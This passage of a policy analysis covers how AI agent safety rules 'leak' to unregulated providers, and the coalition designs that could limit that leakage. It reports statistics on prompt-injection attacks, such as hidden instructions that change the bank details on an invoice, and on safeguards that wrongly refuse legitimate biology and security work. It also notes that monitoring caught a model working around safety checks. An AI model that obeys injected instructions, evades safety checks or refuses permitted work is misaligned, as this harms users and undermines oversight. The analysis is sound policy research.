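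The automated reviewers' low error rates may apply only to routine work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, and that the agent usually needed only one more try after a wrong block. The reviewer also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports that about 7% of chats that use its own reviewer are interrupted at least once. Anthropic's reviewer did much worse when researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich tested it on deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up files without being told which ones. It blocked 19.8% of acceptable actions and let through 81% of unacceptable ones, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

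#### Defences against hidden instructions

Defences against prompt injection can greatly reduce the number of harmless tasks an agent completes. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in a web page or file for an agent to follow, such as an instruction to change the bank details on an invoice. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites a detector that cut the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o on harmless tasks from 69.0% to 41.5% because it mistook ordinary content for attacks. A stricter design called CaMeL stopped every attack in the tests reported in *AgentSys* (2026) but completed only 30% of ordinary tasks. The developers of a competing design, which did better, ran those tests, so CaMeL might perform better if others tested it.

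Strict isolation is also slow. In *AttriGuard* (2026), agents using CaMeL or a similar defence took 10 to 100 times as long as an agent with no defence, whereas simple filters added almost no delay. Newer designs can be cheaper. Customers usually pay for the text a model reads and writes, and one design in *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) used less than half as much text as several rivals to complete the same set of tasks. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that defences that generate more text also take more time and energy.

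Averages can hide a problem for particular jobs. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 works on defences, found that most don't support tasks in which the agent must choose its next step from what it reads. Paying an invoice can be such a task, because the agent has to read the invoice to learn whom to pay and how much. A rule that required the strictest defence could make a payments agent almost useless, which would give its customers a strong reason to leave.

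#### Refusals and computing costs

Filters against misuse now need little extra computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a light check screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a model that uses more computing. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic. Anthropic puts the extra computing at about 1%, compared with the roughly 20% reported for OpenAI's new monitoring of its agents. The two systems do different jobs, and monitoring everything an agent does over a long task is harder than screening conversations.

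False refusals are rare for most customers, but they can make a model almost unusable for a specialist such as a virologist. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards handed some requests about biology and hacking to a weaker model. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an independent tester, saw refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

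Anthropic has since cut the biology interventions by about 85% with an August update, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users of the next version, Fable 5.1, could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. This is consistent with a small test by the web-programming project Ruby on Rails (2026), in which Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a harmless repair job worded like a security report, and Fable 5.1 fixed every fault in it.

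Safeguards still prevent some legitimate work, and that loss can grow again as models become more capable. Kelly's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a post for the agent-security company Waxell, compares two versions of the same model on a test of computer work. The version with stricter safeguards scored 55.8% and the version for vetted users scored 60.9%, so the stricter safeguards prevented about one in twelve of the tasks the model could otherwise complete. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5.1 got a wider safety margin against hacking because it was better at hacking. OpenAI warned in September that the safeguards on Astra might stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

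The trend is good for most business customers. Filters and automated review already place little burden on them, so a rule that required only those would give them little reason to move. Researchers in biology and security still face a heavy burden unless they can get vetted access. Criminals face the heaviest, because a safeguard that works stops exactly what they want to do, and making it more accurate won't reduce that burden.

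### Three estimates

The break-even share, s / (s + k − 1), depends on how much harm a rule removes from activity that stays (s) and how harmful activity becomes after it moves (k). In these estimates, the share that moves is measured by original harm, not by number of tasks.

For everyday business use, suppose companies have agents that pay invoices, and the rule removes half the harm from the payments that stay under it. The coding results suggest that an automated reviewer could do better than this on routine work, and that a person tired of clicking would do worse. Suppose also that a fifth of the harm moves, matching the 10 of every 50 hours that adult sites lost to their rivals when they complied with the age-check laws, and that the harm doubles when it moves. The doubling is a guess, because nobody has recorded which agents customers choose, and the new agent could be many times more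 likely to cheat than the old one, or much less likely.

If the original harm was 100 units, the 80 units that stay are halved to 40 and the 20 that move double to 40, so the total falls to 80. But if the rule requires a person's approval, and that person stops only 13.6% of the harm that stays, the total rises to 109. The result here depends as much on how well the constraint works as on leakage.

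Deliberate misuse moves to uncovered agents more readily. Suppose safeguards remove 90% of the harm from misusers who stay with covered agents, but people responsible for 80% of the harm switch to an open-weight model. The remaining harm then depends heavily on k, which arguably should be no more than 1. These people could have used the open-weight model all along and presumably chose the closed one because it worked better, so they should usually do no more damage after switching. Anthropic says Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities they could not find anywhere else. If so, k would be well below 1 for that kind of misuse until another developer caught up.

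With k at 1, harm falls from 100 to 82. The argument is weaker for people who are forced to learn how to run a model privately and then find that it is cheap and that nobody can close the account. If they then did 1.5 times as much harm as before, the total would rise to 122.

AI development inside companies is the hardest case to estimate. Developers use agents to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models, and a rule might require them to monitor those agents or to wait before using a new model internally. Anthropic's system card reports that monitoring caught its Mythos 5.1 model working around safety checks, and that such incidents and a few similar ones occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. This shows that monitoring catches some problems, but not how much harm it prevents. Suppose it prevents 30% of the harm, and that development becomes three times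 as dangerous when it moves to a company that watches its agents less closely.

The break-even share is then only 13%, which leaves the rule little margin for error. Moving a laboratory takes staff and a great many chips, so perhaps only 10% of the harm would move, and total harm would fall to 93. If 20% moved, total harm would rise to 116. The share may also jump suddenly, because there are so few companies at the frontier that a single developer overtaking a slowed competitor could account for much of the total.

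| Activity | Harm removed if it stays (s) | Harm after moving (k) | Break-even share | Share of harm that moves | Total harm (100 before) | With one input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday business use | 50% | 2 times | 33% | 20% | 80 | 109 if s is 13.6% |
| Deliberate misuse | 90% | The same | 100% | 80% | 82 | 122 if k is 1.5 |
| AI development inside companies | 30% | 3 times | 13% | 10% | 93 | 116 if 20% moves |

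In every row, one plausible change turns a benefit into a loss. The figures are also pessimistic in one respect, because they leave out misusers who would give up. After the age-check laws, half of the viewing hours that left the covered sites moved to other sites and half stopped. If half of the misusers who left the covered agents also gave up and the rest switched, with k at 1, harm would fall to 42 instead of 82.

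Of the three inputs, s is the easiest to measure, because a developer can run the same agent with and without a constraint. Tests can compare agents' safety, but estimating k also requires knowing which agents people switch to. Nobody has yet measured what share of any of these activities moves, and a company's internal research is much harder to observe than the browsing that Brown and colleagues studied.

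### Where the comparisons fail

The harm from an agent's task depends on who gives the instructions, which model carries them out and whether anyone is watching, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted. A 3% leakage rate would therefore be much less reassuring for agents than for carbon, because a few fraudsters could account for most of the harm.

Copying software also costs almost nothing. A foreign steelmaker needs enough furnaces to serve the customers it wants to take from European rivals, and building more takes years. One developer that publishes a model's weights can supply everyone who wants to leave, as long as they can find chips to run it on. Leakage could therefore stay near zero for months and then rise sharply after a single release, a pattern with no good parallel in the older cases.

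Safeguards are just as easy to copy. OpenAI has published the code for its automated reviewer, so a developer in a country with no rules can use it without paying for the research. A steelmaker that learns of a cleaner process, by contrast, still has to buy the equipment. Negative leakage could therefore be more common with agents than it has been with carbon, at least for safeguards that customers don't mind.

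The break-even formula also uses averages, which a single extreme event could outweigh. Suppose a rule cuts everyday harm from 100 units a year to 80, but pushes some dangerous research to a careless developer. This raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cause 100,000 units of harm from 0.1% to 0.13%. The expected harm from catastrophe rises from 100 units a year to 130, so the rule increases total expected harm from 200 units to 210.

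Conversely, a rule that did nothing about everyday harm would still be worth having if it halved the chance of the catastrophe. But a catastrophe with odds of about one in a thousand a year might not happen for centuries, so people could not tell from past incidents whether the rule had raised or lowered the risk.

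## How a coalition for AI agent rules could limit leakage

A country that adopts a safety rule for AI agents bears most of the cost, but other countries share the benefit. If several governments form a coalition and adopt the same rule, customers have fewer providers outside the rule to switch to. Even so, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts it, countries benefit when other nations restrict dangerous AI but would rather keep their own advantages.

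### Why countries stay outside

In 1983 d'Aspremont and colleagues, studying cartels, defined a group as stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Scott Barrett applied this test to environmental treaties in 1994.

Suppose ten identical countries are considering a safety rule for agents. Each country that adopts it loses 5 points and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 2. A country that acts alone gets 2 − 5 = −3, so none does. If a coalition of n countries adopts the rule, each member gets 2n − 5 and each outsider gets 2n.

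| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 4 | 30 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 45 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 60 |
| 10 | 15 | – | 150 |

In this ten-country example, members come out ahead only if at least three countries join. With three members, each gets 1 point. If one left, the other two would each get −1 and would drop the rule, so the country that left would get 0. All three therefore stay. A fourth country would not join, because it gets 6 points outside and would get only 3 inside. The coalition stops at three members and produces less than a third of the benefit that all ten could have had.

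Barrett's models gave a similarly gloomy result. In them, a treaty could keep many members only when it achieved little more than the countries would have achieved separately.

Leakage makes a coalition harder to start. If 40% of the benefit leaks away, each member gives every country only 1.2 points. Four members would lose 0.2 points each, so the coalition needs five, who gain 1 point each. The total for all ten countries is then 35 points, compared with 45 without leakage, even though the coalition has two more members.

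A charge on outsiders can change this. Joining costs a country 5 and brings it 1.2 from its own rule, a net cost of 3.8. However many others have joined, a country does equally well inside or outside if members charge each outsider 3.8, and better inside if they charge more. Without leakage, the break-even charge would be 3.

The example assumes that countries are identical, that the leakage rate stays at 40% as the coalition grows (the carbon forecasts suggest it would fall), and that a country expects the others to drop the rule if its departure makes the rule unprofitable. It also assumes that members can impose the charge at no cost and that outsiders don't retaliate. The least realistic assumption is that a small coalition can charge as much as a large one. A country that sells little to three small members loses little by staying out.

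### Climate clubs

William Nordhaus explored a charge of this kind in his 2015 article *Climate Clubs*. Club members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a single percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. Unlike the EU's border charge, the tariff would be the same for clean and dirty products, because it is meant to make staying outside the club expensive.

Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and modelled tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no club that made large cuts in emissions was stable. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in all or nearly all the regions. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region. A modest penalty might therefore sustain a rule for agents that is cheap to follow, such as automated review of their payments, but probably not a long pause in development.

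Nordhaus's model omits retaliation, which could make both sides poorer. A uniform tariff would also conflict with countries' World Trade Organization commitments to equal treatment, and Nordhaus accepted that clubs would need changes to trade law. Tariffs can benefit large economies at their suppliers' expense, so a powerful member might care more about the tariff than about the climate. Poor countries that emit little would pay the same tariff rate as rich ones that emit a lot. No group of governments has tested the idea, and the Climate Club that the G7 launched in 2022 has no penalty tariff.

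### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have used trade restrictions successfully to protect the ozone layer. The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. It had three features that a coalition for AI agents could copy.

The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries or regional bodies had ratified it, representing two-thirds of world consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controlled, so early members didn't have to act alone. It met that threshold in time to start on 1 January 1989.

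From 1990, members also had to stop importing CFCs from non-members. Later they had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members and buying products containing CFCs from them. A country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers as others joined, but a non-member that could show it followed the rules was exempt from the trade ban. Members considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs, such as electronics cleaned with them, but decided this was impractical because the finished goods looked the same as those made without CFCs.

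Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply. In 1990 members also agreed to create a fund that pays the additional cost of switching to other chemicals, and it has since approved more than $4 billion. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for financial help. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the treaty.

Barrett has given much of the credit to the trade restrictions, but other conditions helped. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they were developing substitutes. Some rich countries also expected to prevent enough skin cancers to make acting alone worthwhile. In the earlier example, a country in that position would receive 6 points from its own rule instead of 2.

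Universal membership of the Montreal Protocol didn't guarantee compliance. By 2010, countries were supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, a chemical used to produce insulating foam. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than expected. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012.

In 2019, Rigby and colleagues traced at least 40% to 60% of the rise in global CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of how the wind carries gases. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam makers who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. China inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. Studies published in 2021 found that global emissions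 had fallen sharply by 2019, and that emissions from eastern China had returned to their level before the rise.

The factories were in a member country, so a ban on trade with outsiders couldn't have stopped them. Other countries discovered the problem because the gas drifted to their instruments, but this still took about six years. A company that secretly runs agents without safeguards releases nothing that other countries can measure, so a coalition would need inspections, records or whistleblowers to detect violations.

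### Barring agents from uncertified countries

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether each country's rules for civilian AI, and its enforcement of them, met a minimum standard. Certified countries would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries.

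In the payments example, a provider would gain nothing by relocating to a country without the approval rule, because its agent could no longer serve customers in certified countries. The AI Act also removes the incentive to relocate, but it doesn't cover agents that a developer builds and uses entirely outside Europe. Certification could cover these agents indirectly, because the developer's government would have to regulate them or see all its developers lose access to customers in certified countries. Certification would also discourage governments from weakening their rules to attract providers.

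*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar proposal for a coalition of democracies. Members would make access to their markets depend on verifiable safety and impose "digital border measures" against uncertified agent services. The paper argues that chip controls only help temporarily, because better methods keep reducing the computing power a dangerous model needs.

A country that sells little AI abroad has little to lose by remaining uncertified. A trade ban also does little to stop a developer from giving its model away or a criminal from downloading it. Customs officers can't tell whether an uncertified agent helped to design a shoe or write a contract, just as they couldn't tell which electronics had been cleaned with CFCs. The ban would have to focus on agents that companies sell directly.

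Under the proposal, careful companies in uncertified countries would lose customers because of their governments' failings. Countries too poor to set up an AI regulator could lose access even if they had no dangerous developers. One of the proposal's models, the Financial Action Task Force, puts countries with weak controls on money laundering on a public "grey list". In an IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Few governments could ignore that much pressure, but most of the people it hurts have not laundered money. Giving poorer countries extra time and funding to comply, as the Montreal Protocol does, would help.

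A coalition without the United States would have to ban many of the best agents or certify a country with no general federal law on AI safety, unless it copied the Montreal exemption and admitted individual American companies that prove they meet the standard. The exemption would preserve trade, but it would put less pressure on the US government to regulate other companies.

### Registering models and agents

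A more modest approach is to let foreign agents into the market only if their developers register them. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes registers for advanced models and autonomous agents. The developer of a model would tell the government confidentially how much computing power and data it had used, how it had tested the model and what risks it knew about, but wouldn't have to pass a test. An agent's entry would be public and, at least at first, would probably name a person or company responsible for what the agent does.

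Companies that bought a model or its services would also have to check its registration or face penalties, just as employers can face penalties for hiring someone without permission to work. Anyone doing business with an agent would have to check that it was registered. If a government found a serious danger, it could revoke the registration, and the agent would lose its customers and trading partners. Hadfield suggests that software might check a model's registration status each time a customer uses the model.

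Customers would find it much harder to switch to a provider that ignores the law if their own banks and suppliers refused to deal with unregistered agents. A French company that hired an unregistered payments agent abroad, for example, would still need a bank to accept the agent's instructions. An American state, by contrast, had to take legal action against each foreign pornography site.

An agent could circumvent this check by pretending to be an employee, and an agent that hacks its victim doesn't have to pass the check. Hadfield leaves open whether companies that download a model for their own use should have to check its registration, partly because open-weight models were considerably smaller than the most advanced closed ones at the time. Kimi K3's size has weakened that reason. Such a requirement could cover law-abiding companies, but a regulator would struggle to find those that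 ignored it.

Registration disrupts trade less than a ban on whole countries, because a careful developer can register no matter where it is based. A start-up in Kenya might manage one form but not 30 different ones, so governments could recognize one another's registers. Hobbyists who share agents online may have no company or lawyer to name on a form, so a strict registration requirement could exclude them along with careless businesses. Governments could exempt small experiments that don't make payments or sign contracts. Hadfield thinks private registers could also help, but they bind only their members and the parties to a transaction, so they can't protect everyone an agent might harm.

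### Duties on the services agents use

An unregistered agent still needs services from other companies. It may rent a server, use an app store, log in to a platform or send money through a bank. A coalition could require these companies to check who is responsible for an agent, limit what it can do and cut it off after a serious breach.

Payment companies have shown how much influence such services can have. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after reports of child abuse material, and within days the site removed its unverified videos. The companies acted without a law aimed at Pornhub, and their decision was effective in countries that had no age-check rules.

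Duties on cloud companies would make it harder to switch to a large open-weight model, because most customers rent the servers it runs on. Payment checks would apply even if the customer owned the server. If a bank required a person to approve any large payment that an agent requested, the customer would gain much less by choosing an agent that doesn't ask for approval. But the bank would need to recognize that the request came from an agent. An accountant could also approve whatever the agent proposed, and a criminal could use stolen accounts or cryptocurrency. Someone who runs a small model at home to plan an attack may not use a cloud company or a bank until it is too late to stop the attack.

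These checks would leave trade in models fairly open, but customers would lose some privacy, since banks and cloud companies would learn more about them. Banks and cloud companies may also refuse anyone who looks risky. When anti-money-laundering rules became stricter, some international banks cut ties with banks in the Caribbean and the Pacific, where the business was too small to justify the cost of checking it. Small developers in poor countries could lose access to servers or payments in the same way. A coalition could reduce this risk by offering standard checks, a way to appeal and protection for companies that follow the procedure.

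### Supervising one another's providers

Members can also enforce one another's rules, as bank regulators do under Basel III's reciprocity principle. A French regulator could make sure that a French provider's agents ask for approval when working for customers in a member country that requires it. The provider couldn't avoid the rule by selling from its home country. A regulator with access to the provider's offices and logs could also find violations more easily than one abroad.

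This does nothing about providers based outside the coalition. It also relies on each regulator to be strict with its own country's companies, and a regulator in a country with one successful AI company may be lenient. Members would need to inspect one another's regulators, which could be awkward.

Where governments lack expertise, private companies could do some of the regulating. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, propose that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. These regulators would compete for business from AI developers, who would have to hire one. If several coalition members licensed the same regulator, one inspection could satisfy all of them. That would reduce the cost of trade and help poorer countries that can't afford their own inspectors.

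But a private regulator that depends on AI companies for its income has a reason to be lenient. Clark and Hadfield illustrate this risk with credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis and Boeing's 737 MAX crashes. Losing its licence would be a serious punishment for a lenient regulator, but governments would need enough expertise to know when to revoke it.

### Chips and models as a reward for joining

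Rewarding countries for joining can have the same effect as charging them for staying out. In the earlier example, a members-only benefit worth more than 3.8 would also make joining worthwhile. Members could offer chips, early access to closed models or help defending against cyberattacks. Safety itself can't serve as the reward, because outsiders benefit from it too.

Tying chip access to membership would discourage large-scale relocation, because a developer that moved to a non-member country could no longer count on buying hardware. It would have little effect on people who already have suitable hardware and open-weight models. Buyers have also evaded chip controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. Early access to models is a weaker incentive if others give similar models away. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China is courting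 the rest of the world with open-source AI. A government that can get a good model free from China has less reason to accept safety rules in return for an American one.

Only countries that control something scarce can offer this reward. The Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, could in principle make exports conditional on safety rules, but the United States could retaliate if this affected its chip supply. Such conditions would also considerably reduce openness, since researchers in non-member countries would lose access along with careless developers. For poorer countries, the offer could be valuable if it came with affordable computing power. If members instead threatened to cut off existing chip sales, poorer countries could feel forced to join.

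### Commitments that wait for others

Governments may be willing to commit to a rule that takes effect only when enough others have made the same commitment. This condition removes the danger of acting alone. It can also ensure that the rule covers most of the market from its first day, although it does not close any route of leakage by itself.

The threshold has to be chosen carefully. Suppose that, in the example without leakage, the rule takes effect only if all ten countries join. Any country that refused would stop the rule and get nothing instead of 15, so each has a reason to join. But the threat to drop the rule isn't very believable. If one country refused, the other nine could still get 13 each by going ahead without it, and the country that refused would get 18. A country might therefore refuse and wait for the others to go ahead anyway.

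A high threshold also gives power to any country that can keep it from being met. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only after countries responsible for 55% of industrialized countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. After the United States withdrew, the treaty couldn't take effect without Russia, which delayed ratification until 2004.

The number of participating countries would be a poor test for when AI agent rules take effect, because most countries have no leading developer. A threshold of two-thirds of the world's AI computing power could not be met without the United States, which has most of it. A threshold based on the share of customers would be easier to meet without American support and would suit rules for everyday agents, because those rules depend on where people use the agents. Poorer countries could promise to join later without delaying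 the start.

Any threshold leaves existing harm unchecked while governments wait, so a threshold makes more sense for expensive rules than for cheap ones. A country has no reason to wait if automated review of an agent's payments costs little and already protects its own companies.

### The Paris Call and the US–China talks

Recent agreements on AI have attracted many signatures but contain almost none of these measures. In September 2026, 20 countries and the European Commission signed a joint statement, reproduced in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The statement called for mandatory testing before release and asked countries to explore an international institution that could set standards and help verify compliance. By 25 September, 26 countries had signed, not including the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26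 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) ("Call from 26 countries for global oversight of AI").

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November and included companies as well as governments. The first list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out Sakana AI, one of the original ten companies.

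Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The signatories include two of the leading developers of closed models, but no Chinese developer appears on either list, including the Chinese companies behind the best open-weight models.

Signatory developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The text acknowledges the danger that people will remove safeguards from open-weight models but doesn't specify a response. Governments promised confidential channels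 for whistleblowers, which could help with the detection problem that the CFC-11 case illustrates.

Signatories also promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize. In a country with no such standards, this promise adds no obligation. The Paris Call sets no common limit on risk and has no trade measure, participation threshold or fund for poorer countries. According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call was too weak. A government faces no penalty for staying outside and can still read the evaluation results that signatories have agreed to publish.

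The United States and China, which were both missing from Paris, agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments described the dialogue as a way to "exchange views on risks and benefits". It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

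When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent then said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). However it works, the agreement wouldn't affect payments agents or AI companies' internal research.

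| Effort | Members | Main promise | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| September call | 26 countries by 25 September, and the European Commission | Support for mandatory testing and possible international oversight | None |
| Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | Disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, outside testing where appropriate | None |
| US–China talks | United States and China | Exchange of views and an incident channel | None |

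A binding agreement between the two countries would have to appeal to whichever was ahead in the AI race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models that country's choice. A country that expects to win may prefer to stay out, but even one with an 80% chance of winning might join if it thought the race was dangerous enough. If it still refused, the other country could offer concessions.

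Each country would also need to know that the other wasn't cheating. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), keeping an agreement is worth 1.5 points more than an open race, and successfully cheating is worth 2.2 points more than the race. A country caught cheating returns to the race and gains nothing. Keeping the agreement is therefore better than cheating if the chance of cheating successfully is below 1.5 / 2.2, or about 68%.

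That would deter a calculating government, but a 68% chance that cheating succeeds is alarming if the secret project could be catastrophic. Reducing that chance to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring. Monitoring is also costly and intrusive, and the countries in the example would accept only enough for inspectors to find an ongoing violation after 18 months on average. At that rate, inspectors would need almost three and a half years to have a 90% chance of finding a secret project. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how an agreement can satisfy both governments and still leave everyone exposed to a large risk.

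Talks and an incident channel could still be a useful start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then moving in stages to strict limits backed by diplomacy and economic sanctions. It lists countries staying outside the agreement as one way the plan could fail.

### A small strict group or a broad weak one

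Governments that want binding rules must choose between starting with a few willing countries and waiting for a larger group to agree on weaker ones. Suppose a small group of countries accounts for 40 of every 100 units of harm from everyday business agents. As in the earlier estimate for business use, a fifth of the group's harm moves elsewhere and doubles, while its rule halves the rest. The original 40 units become 32, half of them now outside the group, and the world total falls from 100 to 92.

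A broad agreement covers 90 units but removes only 10% of the harm, because its members could agree only on a weak rule. If nothing moves, the total falls to 91, which is almost the same as the small, strict group's total when it does nothing to limit leakage. If the small group uses registration or payment checks to halve the amount that moves, its total falls to 86. A strict group may therefore do no better than the weak agreement unless it can limit leakage.

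How they develop later matters at least as much. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1998 that an organization can achieve deeper cooperation if it starts with its most committed members and admits others over time, because reluctant founders would hold it back. But the Montreal Protocol suggests that the first rule needn't be very strict. Members first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, and agreed to phase them out only later, when substitutes had improved. The protocol did restrict trade with outsiders from the start. The Paris Call could also grow stricter, but outsiders lose nothing by waiting to see whether it does.

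The choice also depends on which activity the rule is meant to control. For everyday agents, a group with many customers, such as the EU, the UK, Japan and Canada, could begin without the United States or China, because foreign providers want to sell there. Such a group would find it harder to reduce deliberate misuse, since the best open-weight models come from China and criminals anywhere can download them. A rule for AI development inside companies would achieve little without the United States, where most of the leading developers are, and could backfire if a less careful developer elsewhere caught up.

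Incident reporting is the best candidate for a broad agreement. It places little burden on members, and a warning about an escaped agent or a new way of stealing money is more useful when more countries receive it. Sharing such warnings also gives companies no reason to leave a country. Governments could therefore invite every country to join a reporting system, while a smaller group adopts approval rules, registration and payment checks, and admits others once they can meet the same standard.
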